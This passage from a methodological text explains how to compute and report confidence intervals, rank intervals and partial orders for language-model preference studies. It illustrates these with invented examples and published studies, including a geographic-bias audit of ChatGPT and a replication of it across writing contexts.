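Repeating prompts is still useful for separating variation due to wording from variation due to random sampling. One vote per prompt gives a correct standard error but can't separate the two, while two or three repeats per prompt are enough to do so. The best split between prompts and repeats also depends on whether the prompts are a sample or a complete list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a study that samples M of the N items in a benchmark, and the part due to differences between items is multiplied by 1 − M/N. That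 part is zero when the study uses every item, so only more repeats can then reduce the variance.

Wording effects are worse for preferences than for grades in one respect. Kishore distinguishes prompts that make a model harsher on every answer from prompts that change which answers it rates higher. Uniform harshness doesn't change the order of the answers. Wording can't affect forced choices in a similarly harmless way, because one outcome's gain is another's loss. Any effect on the vote shares therefore changes the differences between utilities.

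### Intervals from the fitted model

The parametric bootstrap simulates votes instead of resampling them. If the fitted utilities predict that x beats y 73% of the time, each simulated study draws 20 new votes for that pair at that rate. It does the same for every other pair, then refits the utilities.

A quicker method needs only the original fit. The likelihood measures how well a set of utilities predicts the votes, and the fitted utilities maximise its logarithm. The sharper the peak of the log-likelihood, the more a small change in the utilities worsens the predictions, and the more precisely the votes determine the utilities. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the peak, describes this curvature, and inverting its negative gives approximate variances and covariances. The votes do not determine the anchor or, in a Thurstonian model with a free σ for each outcome, the scale,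 so the inversion fails unless the researcher fixes them.

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on the same data. They had eight models write competing programs for six games, in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. They reported the results as Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The top model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a rating of 1389, with a standard error of 18 from the Hessian. An ordinary bootstrap, which resampled tournaments, and a parametric bootstrap, which simulated them from the fitted model, gave similar uncertainties with 1,000 repetitions each. Pairs of models kept their original order 98.3% of the time in the ordinary bootstrap and 97.8% in the parametric one.

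The agreement between the three methods suggests that the arithmetic is right, but all three treated the tournament as the unit, so their agreement can't show whether that was the right choice. It was certainly better than using rounds, because the same model tended to win most of the rounds in a tournament, and counting all 25,200 rounds as independent would have exaggerated the amount of data.

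For claims about new games, the sampling unit should be the game rather than the tournament. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1641 in one game and 1248 in another. Treating the six games as a sample of possible games gives a standard error of about 53 points on its average rating, three times the published figure. A preference study that uses a single prompt and computes its intervals from the Hessian similarly leaves out variation between prompts, and it can't estimate that variation without a second prompt.

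### Anchors and differences

The interval on a single utility shows the uncertainty in its distance from the anchor. In *GraphForge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) rated models on office tasks and used GLM-5.3 as the anchor, fixing its rating at 1667 in all 10,000 resamples, so its published interval runs from 1667.0 to 1667.0. The noise in GLM-5.3's results is instead included in every other model's interval.

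Take an invented example in which the anchor is the average of a long list of outcomes. Outcome x has a utility of 0.80 and y has 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.10. "No change" happens to sit at 0, with a standard error of 0.15, and the three errors are independent. If the researcher makes "no change" the anchor instead, the point estimates stay where they are, but the intervals change:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval, average as anchor | 95% interval, "no change" as anchor |
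|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "No change" | 0 | −0.29 to 0.29 | 0 to 0 |
| x | 0.80 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 1.15 |
| y | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| x minus y | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.63 | 0.07 to 0.63 |

The intervals for x and y overlap under both anchors, and heavily under one of them. A reader might conclude that the two utilities could be equal, but the interval on their difference excludes zero either way. Overlap is misleading because it requires x to be near the bottom of its interval and y near the top of its own at the same time, which is unlikely when the errors are independent. It is even less likely when they move together, as they do when both contain the noise of the same anchor. The variance of the difference takes this into account:

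$$\text{Var}(x - y) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x, y)$$

A bootstrap makes the formula unnecessary, because the interval can be found by subtracting the two utilities within each resample and taking percentiles of the results. This also accounts for asking about both outcomes under the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* points out that when models are compared and every model answers every prompt, the prompts' shared effects cancel, so widening the interval by the design effect would be a correction in the wrong direction. Likewise, if a wording raises x and y equally relative to "no change", it adds uncertainty to the individual utilities but not to their difference.

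When the interval on a difference contains zero, *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* calls the order "statistically unresolved". This doesn't mean that the utilities are equal. To claim that, a researcher would have to say in advance how small a gap counts as negligible, say 0.1, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. (Turning many differences into ranks also requires wider intervals, which hold for all of them together.)

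### When the interval misleads

Repeating the same prompt adds almost no information when a model is nearly deterministic. Suppose a model picks x all 20 times under seven of ten wordings, and y all 20 times under the other three. Resampling votes within each prompt gives 70% every time, so the interval has no width. Resampling prompts gives a standard error of 14 percentage points. If all ten wordings favour x, however, even resampling prompts gives a zero-width interval. An exact binomial calculation better reflects the uncertainty in this case, because ten out of ten is compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 26% of wordings favouring y.

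Unanimous votes also cause a problem in the fit. If an outcome wins every vote, raising its utility always improves the predictions, so the best estimate is infinite and the software stops at some large number that depends on its settings. This can happen in the bootstrap even when it doesn't happen in the original data, because an outcome that lost only one vote will lose none in about 37% of resamples of the votes. A common remedy is to add a penalty for extreme utilities, as Plomecka and colleagues do in the model that schedules their games. The penalty keeps every estimate finite, but its strength affects the size of the largest utilities, so a study should report that strength. For their leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues discard resamples in which the fit fails to converge. A preference study that does this should report how many it dropped, since those may be the resamples with the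 most extreme utilities.

When pairs are chosen adaptively, as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, a new run would start with different votes and go on to ask about different pairs. A simple bootstrap misses this variation because it reuses the pairs from the original run. One solution is to simulate the whole procedure, including the choice of pairs, from the fitted model. Another is to replay it on complete data, as Plomecka and colleagues did 200 times with a chess tournament in which every model had played every other 40 times. Their adaptive method used 24% of the games and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. Its ratings were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 36 points against 34, so choosing pairs adaptively can improve the order without improving the utilities.

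A wrong choice model is the hardest error to notice. Suppose a language model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 70% of the time. A Thurstonian model with equal σ fits this best by giving all three the same utility and predicting 50% for every pair. With 20,000 votes per pair, the intervals on the utility differences would be tiny and centred on zero, even though the language model has a clear preference in every pair. A parametric bootstrap would give equally narrow intervals, because it simulates votes from the 50% predictions.

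Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies that sampling noise could not explain even when they held the prompt and option order fixed, so averaging over wordings is not the only cause. Their alternative, a mixture of several orderings, can also produce intervals that are far too narrow. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway-car dilemmas, it estimates 4.89 effective orderings, with an interval of 4.86 to 4.91. But in their tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well and did worse with five.

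*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) gives a formal test of whether votes fit any model of this family. The result can depend on how the test divides the data. In one application, the test rejected the fit for 60% of random divisions. A simpler check is to list the pairs with the largest gaps between predicted and observed vote shares and publish that list with the intervals.

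## Rank intervals and partial orders

The rank of an outcome is one plus the number of outcomes with a higher utility, so it changes in whole steps. If x has a utility of 0.801 and y has 0.800, lowering x's utility by 0.002 swaps their positions. The same change doesn't affect the rank of an outcome with no close neighbours. A negligible error in utility can therefore change an outcome's rank, and can change it by many places when many outcomes have similar utilities.

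### Why percentiles of bootstrapped ranks mislead

One way to compute rank intervals is to rank the outcomes again in each bootstrap resample, then take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each outcome's ranks. The OECD has used a similar procedure to publish a "range of ranks" for countries in PISA, its international school test. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, show that this method can fail badly near ties. When an item is tied with others in a list of more than two, its interval contains the true rank less than 95% of the time, and this coverage can fall towards zero as the list grows.

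Suppose 50 outcomes have almost the same utility, one is first by a tiny margin, and the errors on the 50 estimates are independent and equally large. Noise then almost entirely determines the estimated ranking, so the outcome that is really first could rank anywhere from 1st to 50th. Each resample adds more noise without removing the original noise. The 95% percentile interval includes rank 1 only if the outcome comes first in at least 2.5% of resamples, which requires its original estimate to have been fairly high by chance. This happens in about one study in five, so the interval misses this outcome's true rank about 80% of the time.

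Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, explain that the central limit theorem, which justifies most bootstrap intervals, does not apply to ranks because ranks are discrete.

How much this matters depends on how many items are nearly tied. *AmbiHTMLBench* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten models by how faithfully they turn images of pages into HTML, and bootstrapped the pages to get rank intervals. Its close scores come in pairs. For example, the models that scored 102.87 and 100.86 both have a rank interval of 2 to 3. Percentile intervals work when there are only two items to rank, so these are probably about right. They are much riskier for a list of 500 outcomes when many in the middle are nearly tied.

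### From differences to ranks

Mogstad and colleagues avoid the problem by never estimating how the ranks are distributed. A rank depends only on which utility differences are positive and which are negative, and standard methods work for the differences. Applied to fitted utilities, their basic method looks like this:

1. Fit the utilities, then bootstrap them to get a standard error for the difference between every two outcomes.
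2. In each resample, measure how far each difference has moved from its original estimate, in standard errors. Record only the largest movement, ignoring its sign.
3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest movements. This is the critical value, c.
4. Give every difference an interval of its estimate plus or minus c standard errors.
5. For each outcome j, count the outcomes that certainly beat it, meaning that the whole interval for j's utility minus theirs lies below zero. Call this number A. Then count the outcomes that j certainly beats, and call that number B.
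6. If there are M outcomes, report that j has a rank between A + 1 and M − B.

Step 2 gives the intervals simultaneous coverage, meaning that in about 95% of studies every interval contains its true difference. In those studies, every claim from step 5 is correct. At least A outcomes rank above j and at least B rank below it, so j's true rank lies in the reported range. The same holds for every other outcome. Ties cause no false claims in these studies, because an interval that contains a true difference of zero leads to no claim in either direction.

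In an invented example with five outcomes, every difference has a standard error of 0.2. If the estimates are independent, normal and equally precise, c is about 2.73, so the margin on each difference is 2.73 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55.

| Outcome | Utility | Certainly beaten by (A) | Certainly beats (B) | Rank interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
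| S | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| T | −1.0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

P, Q and R differ by at most 0.4, which is less than the margin, so they share ranks 1 to 3. S is 0.7 below R and 1.1 above T, so S ranks fourth and T ranks fifth.

The figure of 2.73 comes from John Tukey's method for comparing all pairs in a group. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) combines Tukey's method with the same kind of counting and applies the combination to 61 Dutch hospitals. When the errors are correlated or unequal, as they usually are for fitted utilities, researchers have to find c by resampling or simulation.

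One shortcut is to use the ordinary 95% interval for each difference, which in this example has a margin of 1.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.39. P and R are 0.4 apart, so this would put P above R. Each interval is valid on its own, but five utilities make ten pairs. If all five utilities were equal, at least one pair would appear to differ in 29% of studies.

The other shortcut is to put an interval around each utility and check which intervals overlap. For all five intervals to hold at once, each needs a margin of about 0.36. R then runs from 0.44 to 1.16 and S from −0.26 to 0.46, so they overlap and the study can't rank R above S, even though its data support that ranking. In simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, this approach never gave narrower rank intervals than using the differences did, and sometimes gave intervals almost twice as wide.

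The critical value rises with the length of the list, because more pairs mean more chances of a large error. Under the same assumptions, it is about 4.0 for 50 outcomes and 4.9 for 500. Suppose 50 outcomes are spaced 0.15 apart and every difference still has a standard error of 0.2. The margin is then 0.8, so the outcome in 25th place has a rank interval of 20 to 30, and the outcome in first place has one of 1 to 6. Adding outcomes for completeness therefore makes it harder to rank the ones the study is about.

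Mogstad and colleagues also describe a stepwise version that can narrow the intervals without more data. It treats "x beats y" and "y beats x" as separate claims. It accepts the claims that pass the first round, recalculates c for the rest, which may let more pass, and repeats until no new claims pass. The reverse of an accepted claim has to stay in the calculation, because removing it can let through too many claims in the wrong direction. The gains were small in their main simulations. The stepwise version does not narrow the intervals in the five-outcome example, because c cannot fall below about 2.34, its value for P, Q and R alone, and the largest gap among those three is only 2 standard errors.

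### One outcome or the whole list

If a study concerns the rank of a single outcome, such as "the model is shut down" among 50 possible events, it needs a marginal interval, which has 95% coverage for that outcome alone. The method is the same, except that the maximum in step 2 includes only the differences that involve that outcome. In the example, this reduces the number of differences from ten to four and the critical value from 2.73 to 2.44.

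The marginal guarantee assumes that the researchers picked the outcome before they saw the ranking. If they highlight an outcome because it ranked surprisingly high, they have in effect searched the whole list and should use the simultaneous interval. Simultaneous intervals are also right for a published table, because readers will look for whatever interests them. With marginal intervals, a table of 50 outcomes could contain two or three wrong intervals on average and still meet its stated coverage.

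A third kind of result is a set of outcomes that contains all the true top τ with 95% confidence, where τ is a number such as 3 or 10. The simplest way to build the set is to include every outcome whose best possible rank is τ or better. In the example, this gives P, Q and R for both the top one and the top three. The top three are therefore known with 95% confidence, but any of them could be first.

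Unequal standard errors make neighbouring outcomes look quite different. Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with estimates of how well children from poor families do in five areas of the United States:

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Rank interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
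| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

Albany has by far the most precise estimate but still has no definite rank, because the estimate for Jordan is so noisy. In a preference study, an outcome with few votes can likewise widen the rank intervals of outcomes that have many votes.

### Drawing the partial order

A partial order shows which outcomes beat which, and leaves the other pairs unordered. For the five-outcome example it looks like this:

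```
P    Q    R
 \   |   /
  \  |  /
     S
     |
     T
```

An outcome beats every outcome you can reach from it by following the lines downward. There is no line from P to T because the route through S already shows that P beats T. P, Q and R have no lines between them, and their left-to-right order means nothing. The study orders seven of the ten pairs.

Unordered pairs do not always form neat tiers, even if P, Q and R look like one. For example, three other outcomes might have utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with the same margin of 0.55. The first beats the third, but the second can't be separated from either. Putting all three in one tier would hide the difference between the first and third, while splitting them into two tiers would separate an unordered pair. Their rank intervals are 1 to 2, 1 to 3, and 2 to 3, so the first and third overlap at rank 2 even though their order is clear.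 Readers can't reliably recover the partial order from rank intervals alone, which is a good reason to publish the intervals for the differences as well.

An unordered pair may still differ considerably. The interval for P minus R runs from about −0.15 to 0.95. If the combined spread of the two draws is 1, the model's true rate of choosing P over R could be anywhere from 44% to 83%. Separating P from R would take nearly twice as much independent data, and separating Q from R would take about 30 times as much if their true gap is 0.1. Where most of the uncertainty comes from wording, the extra data should come from new wordings rather than more repeats of the existing ones.

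More data will not always narrow the rank intervals. In the earlier example of a three-way cycle, the fitted utilities are all equal, so each outcome has a rank interval of 1 to 3, whether there are 20 votes per pair or 20,000. The intervals for the differences in utility show when this is happening. Wide ones mean that the study is too small, whereas very narrow ones around zero mean either that the outcomes are about equal or that a single ranking is the wrong description.

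### Ten chatbots and 140,000 human votes

The largest application of this method to language models ranks the models themselves, using votes from people. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai analysed about 140,000 votes from the Arena website. They kept ten well-known chatbots and let the utility of each one depend on the prompt:

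$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^\top \beta_i$$

Here x is a list of ten zeros and ones that records which tags a prompt has, such as Code, Creativity or Math. β₀ᵢ is the utility of chatbot i on a prompt with no tags, and βᵢ contains the amount each tag adds or subtracts. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities, then calculated rank intervals for each tag on its own.

Most of the intervals are wide, even with this many votes. On prompts tagged only Technical Accuracy, Grok-4 has an estimated rank of 6, but its interval of 1 to 10 covers every possible rank. The intervals for Amazon Nova on Problem Solving and Qwen-Max on Creative Writing are just as wide. Of the 100 intervals for ten chatbots on ten tags, only two contain a single rank, with Grok-4 first on Specificity and Amazon Nova last on Creativity.

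Those 100 intervals are marginal, so up to five of them could be wrong on average. Grok-4's [1, 1], the only one of its kind in the tables, stands out because it is so narrow, and a marginal interval offers less protection than it seems to when it is singled out for that reason. Real prompts also tend to have several tags. The paper's example, a request for brand names that combine Lego with writing résumés, has three. A ranking for "Specificity and nothing else" therefore relies on the effects of tags adding up. The researchers also split longer conversations into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, which may make the intervals too narrow.

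They did calculate simultaneous intervals in a second analysis, which used an older set of about 55,000 votes and let the utilities of five chatbots depend on the length of the prompt. Here are three of the ranges:

| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 to 87 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 5 |
| 240 to 350 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
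| 1,127 or more | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

The order is almost complete on short prompts, but on very long ones no chatbot can be ranked above another. The analysis models each chatbot's utility as a straight line in prompt length, and the slopes are too uncertain to tell apart, so the uncertainty about the gaps between utilities grows as prompts get longer. The lack of a ranking on long prompts therefore doesn't show that the chatbots are equally good at them.

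Researchers studying preferences could replace the chatbots with outcomes and the tags with contexts, and get a separate set of rank intervals for each context. They would need to decide whether the 95% guarantee should hold within each context or across all of them together. A claim such as "x is in the top three everywhere" calls for a guarantee across all contexts, which requires a larger critical value.

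### Small samples and software

The method above assumes that the utility estimates are roughly normally distributed, which may not be true when votes are few or very one-sided. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption for polls in which each respondent picks one party from a list. It compares two parties using only the respondents who picked one of them. If the parties were equally popular, each of these respondents would be equally likely to have picked either, so we can calculate the exact probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in the same direction. This probability is 0.0013 for a split of 17 to 3 and 0.058 for 14 to 6.

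Comparing all pairs of five parties takes 20 such tests, one in each direction for each pair. To allow for the number of tests, the researchers use Holm's procedure, which sorts the probabilities and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/20, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The 17–3 split could pass the first threshold, but the 14–6 split would fail even the last, 0.05. The researchers then count the claims that pass to get A and B, as before.

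The exact method sometimes gives narrower rank intervals than the bootstrap version of the difference method. In data from the 2019 Australian Election Survey for Greater Melbourne, the exact method's marginal rank interval for the Greens contained only rank 4, while the bootstrap interval ran from 3 to 7. In some other areas, the bootstrap intervals were slightly narrower.

This works for a language model that repeatedly names its favourite from a full list. It does not directly fit forced choices, where each vote involves only two outcomes and the ranking comes from a fitted model. Chandra and Xie offer a more general method that covers Plackett–Luce models, which extend Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options. Anyone who knew the exact random noise behind the data could work out the true utilities. Because the noise is unknown, Chandra and Xie simulate many possible sets of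 it, work out the utilities each set implies, and build a confidence set from the resulting rankings. Its coverage holds at any sample size if the choice model is correct and no two true utilities are equal.

*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) shows how to apply the difference method to large samples when each question asks only for the favourite among several options. A preference study could use this to ask about four or five outcomes at a time.

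"Exact" and "finite-sample" refer only to random sampling. An exact test is invalid if it treats a model's 20 identical answers to the same prompt as answers from 20 independent respondents.

For most preference studies, the easiest tool is *csranks*, a free R package (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024). It has functions for marginal intervals, simultaneous intervals and sets for the top τ, and can apply the stepwise improvement to the intervals. The package needs only the estimates and their covariance matrix, so researchers can fit the utilities in any software. It simulates normal errors with those covariances to find the critical value.

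The covariances matter because fitted utilities share votes and an anchor. In the earlier example with "no change" as the anchor, x and y each have a standard error of 0.18. Entering only these standard errors treats the estimates as independent and gives a standard error of about 0.25 for the difference, when the correct value is 0.14. An older package, ICRanks, assumes independent normal estimates, so it has the same problem.

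### Are wide intervals useless?

A ranking can be worth publishing even if the 25th outcome could be 20th or 30th, because few conclusions depend on exact positions. When Mogstad and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 PISA reading scores of 36 countries, they could not say which country was best. Estonia had the highest score, but its marginal rank interval was 1 to 5. Still, only eight countries could have been in the top three and only five in the bottom three, so anyone looking for school systems to study would have a short list.

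Narrow rank intervals are more likely at the ends of a ranking than in the middle. When the researchers ranked all 741 commuting zones in the United States by children's prospects, the intervals were narrowest at the top and bottom because the estimates there were further apart. The standard errors there were not especially small. If a model's utilities follow the same pattern, with a few outcomes it strongly favours or rejects and many close together in between, the top and bottom of its ranking will be the most reliable parts.

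Sometimes the intervals give almost no information about rank. Mogstad and colleagues also used data on families that moved to examine estimates of how much each area itself improves children's prospects. Among the 50 largest areas, Seattle came first with an interval of 1 to 38, and they could not rule any area out of the top five. It is still useful to know this before acting on the ranking. A housing programme in the Seattle area helped poor families move to "high-opportunity" neighbourhoods, which it defined as roughly the top third by estimated mobility. Mogstad and colleagues point out that a neighbourhood could have made the list through noise alone.

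A confidence level below 95% might be enough for a ranking that won't guide major decisions, but lowering the level still yields few exact ranks. In the ranking of the 50 largest areas by children's prospects, where the estimates were very precise, only one area had an exact rank at 90% confidence, and only four did at 10%.

Asking a narrower question helps more. A researcher who names one pair of outcomes in advance can use the ordinary margin of 1.96 standard errors, compared with about 4.9 for all pairs in a list of 500. To claim that a model prefers every outcome in one group to every outcome in another, a researcher needs simultaneous intervals only for the pairs with one outcome from each group, and the order within each group can stay unknown. To claim that an outcome is in the top ten, a researcher needs its rank interval to end at 10 or better, regardless of where it starts.

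## Reporting preferences across contexts

A rank interval from one context can be narrow and correct but still describe only that context. A model may choose outcome x over outcome y when asked a bare question, but choose y when writing a Reddit post. To show such differences, researchers have to publish the results for each context side by side.

### What to publish

A distribution over contexts has four parts:

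- a named set of contexts, with the exact prompt for each;
- the utility or rank of each outcome in each context, with its interval;
- the spread of those values between contexts;
- for any pair of outcomes that the paper discusses, the share of contexts in which one beats the other.

In the invented example below, the combined spread of the two draws is 1 in every context, so the utility gaps are all on the same scale. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.13.

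| Context | Utility of x | Utility of y | x minus y | 95% interval | Predicted votes for x |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare question | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 66% |
| News article | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| School essay | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Product review | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 | 54% |
| Reddit post | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 31% |
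| Average | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 | 55% |

The model prefers x to y in three of the five contexts. In Reddit posts it picks y more than two times in three, and in product reviews the order is unresolved. If a paper printed only the bottom row, readers would see a preference for x, with an interval that excludes zero, but not the differences between contexts.

The range can overstate how much the gaps vary between contexts. The gaps in the table run from −0.50 to 0.40, a range of 0.90, but five estimates this noisy would differ by about 0.3 from lowest to highest even if the true gap were the same everywhere. Ranges also grow as researchers add contexts. The standard deviation doesn't have this tendency, and it can be corrected for sampling noise. The five gaps have a variance of 0.132, of which sampling noise accounts for about 0.016, so the standard deviation between contexts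 is roughly √0.116 = 0.34.

The data don't show a difference between the bare question and the product review, even though the order is clear in one and unresolved in the other. The gap changes by 0.30 between them, and the interval on that change runs from −0.05 to 0.65. If all five intervals have to hold at once, the margin rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, and only the bare question and the Reddit post give a clear order. The reversal still holds, but the count of "three of five contexts" drops to one of five.

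### The silicon gaze

The largest test of context so far began as a reply to *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), an audit of how ChatGPT ranks places. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. Each named two countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods and asked which had, for example, smarter people or better pizza. A minimal prompt forced the model to answer with one of the two names. The 311 comparisons used ranged from purely subjective ones to those with well-defined statistics behind them.

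An audit of ChatGPT concluded that the model favours Western, white and affluent places, and that this bias is "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI". The University of Oxford's press announcement for the audit, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), reports that richer, well-documented regions repeatedly rank well in ChatGPT's answers.

Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice suppresses nuance and that rankings may change as OpenAI updates its models. In a pilot, GPT-4o-mini's answers diverged from the larger GPT-4o's by less than 3%, and its choices rarely depended on the order of the options. These results are encouraging for the minimal prompt, but they provide no evidence about other tasks.

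### Five models in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues repeated a small part of the audit, varying the context. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four of the five contexts were writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a vlog (a video diary). For these, they named the task above the question, as in "You are writing a reddit post". Below the options, they told the model to reason within that task and then choose, with up to 768 tokens for its reply. The fifth context, "neutral", was the question alone. The prompts did not assign the model a persona.

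The researchers picked tasks that differ in formality, audience and point of view. News articles and school essays are formal, Reddit posts and vlogs are informal, and a vlog script also has to be in the first person.

The study used 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South, which make 105 pairs. For each pair, the models chose which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture, more democracy and a higher life expectancy. Each model answered each question 20 times in each order in each context, for a total of 126,000 answers per model. Including a second experiment on 50 outcomes, the study collected over 1.2 million choices.

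For each model and trait, the researchers compared every two contexts, which makes 300 tests. They used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which takes each pair of countries separately and then adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_k (a_k - e_k)\right]^2}{\sum_k v_k}$$

For country pair k, $a_k$ is how often the first-listed country wins in one of the two contexts, $e_k$ is how often it would win there if the context made no difference, and $v_k$ is the variance of $a_k$. A large χ² means that the wins differed between the two contexts by more than chance would explain.

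Of the 300 tests, 111 (37%) were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 15 expected by chance alone. The share was 40% for the four subjective traits and 31% for democracy and life expectancy. It ranged across models from 25% for Llama-3.1-8B (15 of 60 tests) to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60).

The 37% may understate how much the rankings changed. The formula adds up the shifts before squaring them, so a context that moves Brazil up against Peru and France down against Japan can produce a total near zero. Which shifts cancel depends on which country of each pair is listed first. A second test avoids this by ranking the countries in every repeat and comparing each country's ranks between contexts. After a correction for the number of tests, 77% of the combinations of model, country and trait changed rank between at least two contexts. That figure is high partly because a combination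 was counted if any one of its ten comparisons showed a change.

To measure how far preferences moved, which neither percentage does, the researchers subtracted the average rank of the Northern countries from the average rank of the Southern ones. A positive gap means the model favours the North, and the largest possible gap is 7.5, when all seven Northern countries rank above all eight Southern ones. On subjective traits, the gap differed by an average of 1.9 positions between the contexts where a model most and least favoured the North. Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured the North more on the bare question and less in vlog scripts.

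The gap on democracy and life expectancy moved by only 0.4 positions, but this is weak evidence of stability because the measure has little room to move on these traits. Llama-3.3-70B's gap was 7.5 on both traits in all five contexts, so any changes in its ordering were within the North or within the South, and the gap doesn't measure those.

How much of the audit's conclusion holds depends on what "intrinsic" means. On subjective traits, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South overall, which is evidence against a Northern bias in generative AI in general. Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards the North in every context, and only the size of its bias varied. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini, the model that Kerche and colleagues audited, so its ranking could be more stable than those of the other models. All of these results are compatible with the weaker claim that every model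 has some geographic bias.

### Context against wording and temperature

Each context in the main experiment had only one wording, so a difference between "news" and "Reddit" could be due to the wording rather than the context. To check this, Trhlik and colleagues reran Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts, at other temperatures, and without reasoning. The table shows the number of significant results from the same test.

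| Comparison | Significant tests | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Between contexts, original run | 22 of 60 | 3 |
| Original wording against paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 1.5 |
| Temperature 1 against five lower temperatures | 8 of 150 | 7.5 |
| Between contexts, paraphrased prompts | 31 of 60 | 3 |
| Between contexts, no reasoning | 41 of 60 | 3 |

The temperature result is what chance would produce. The paraphrase result, three of 30, is hardly above chance, since 30 independent tests with no real effect would reach three or more about one time in five. The context result is clearly above chance, and the effect reappears with new wording.

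The paraphrase did have some effect. In the test on ranks, 8.9% of comparisons between the two wordings were significant after correction, against 35.6% of comparisons between contexts. One country moved four places in the ranking of 15 when only the wording changed. Trhlik and colleagues are a little too dismissive when they describe paraphrasing as "incidental noise".

The sizes are easier to judge from the North–South gap itself. These are Llama-3.3-70B's gaps on the subjective traits:

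| Context | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Trhlik and colleagues compare the 2.0-position swing across contexts with the average paraphrase shift of 0.15, and call the difference an order of magnitude. But the 2.0 is the distance between the two most extreme of five contexts, while the 0.15 is an average distance between two wordings. The average distance between two contexts, in the original wording, is 0.88, about six times the paraphrase shift. Without the vlog script, that average falls to 0.30, twice the paraphrase shift. For this model and measure, then, the effect of context is mostly a difference between vlog scripts and the other four contexts. Readers could see this from the results for each of the five contexts, but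 not from "22 of 60".

The rerun without reasoning is the clearest warning against counting significant tests. Nearly twice as many were significant, 41 against 22, yet the difference between the neutral and vlog gaps halved, from 2.0 positions to 1.0. The answers were less noisy without reasoning, so the test could detect smaller shifts. On life expectancy, nine of the ten comparisons between contexts were significant while the North–South gap stayed at 7.5 throughout. (The smaller shifts may also have another cause. In this rerun only the line above the question changed with the context, because the line below it simply requested an answer.)

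The same problem affects comparisons between models. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of significant tests and Llama-3.1-8B the smallest. But in four of the five contexts, Claude also gave the same answer in both orders more often than the other models did. This left more usable data and probably less noise, which could also explain why more of its tests were significant. Five models are too few to separate the two explanations.

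### The bare question is also a context

In the country experiment, the neutral context, a bare question, was closer to an extreme, although researchers tend to treat it as context-free. For Llama-3.3-70B, the neutral gap was 2.68, while the other four contexts averaged 1.93. In the experiment on 50 outcomes, neutral was the second most divergent context, after Reddit.

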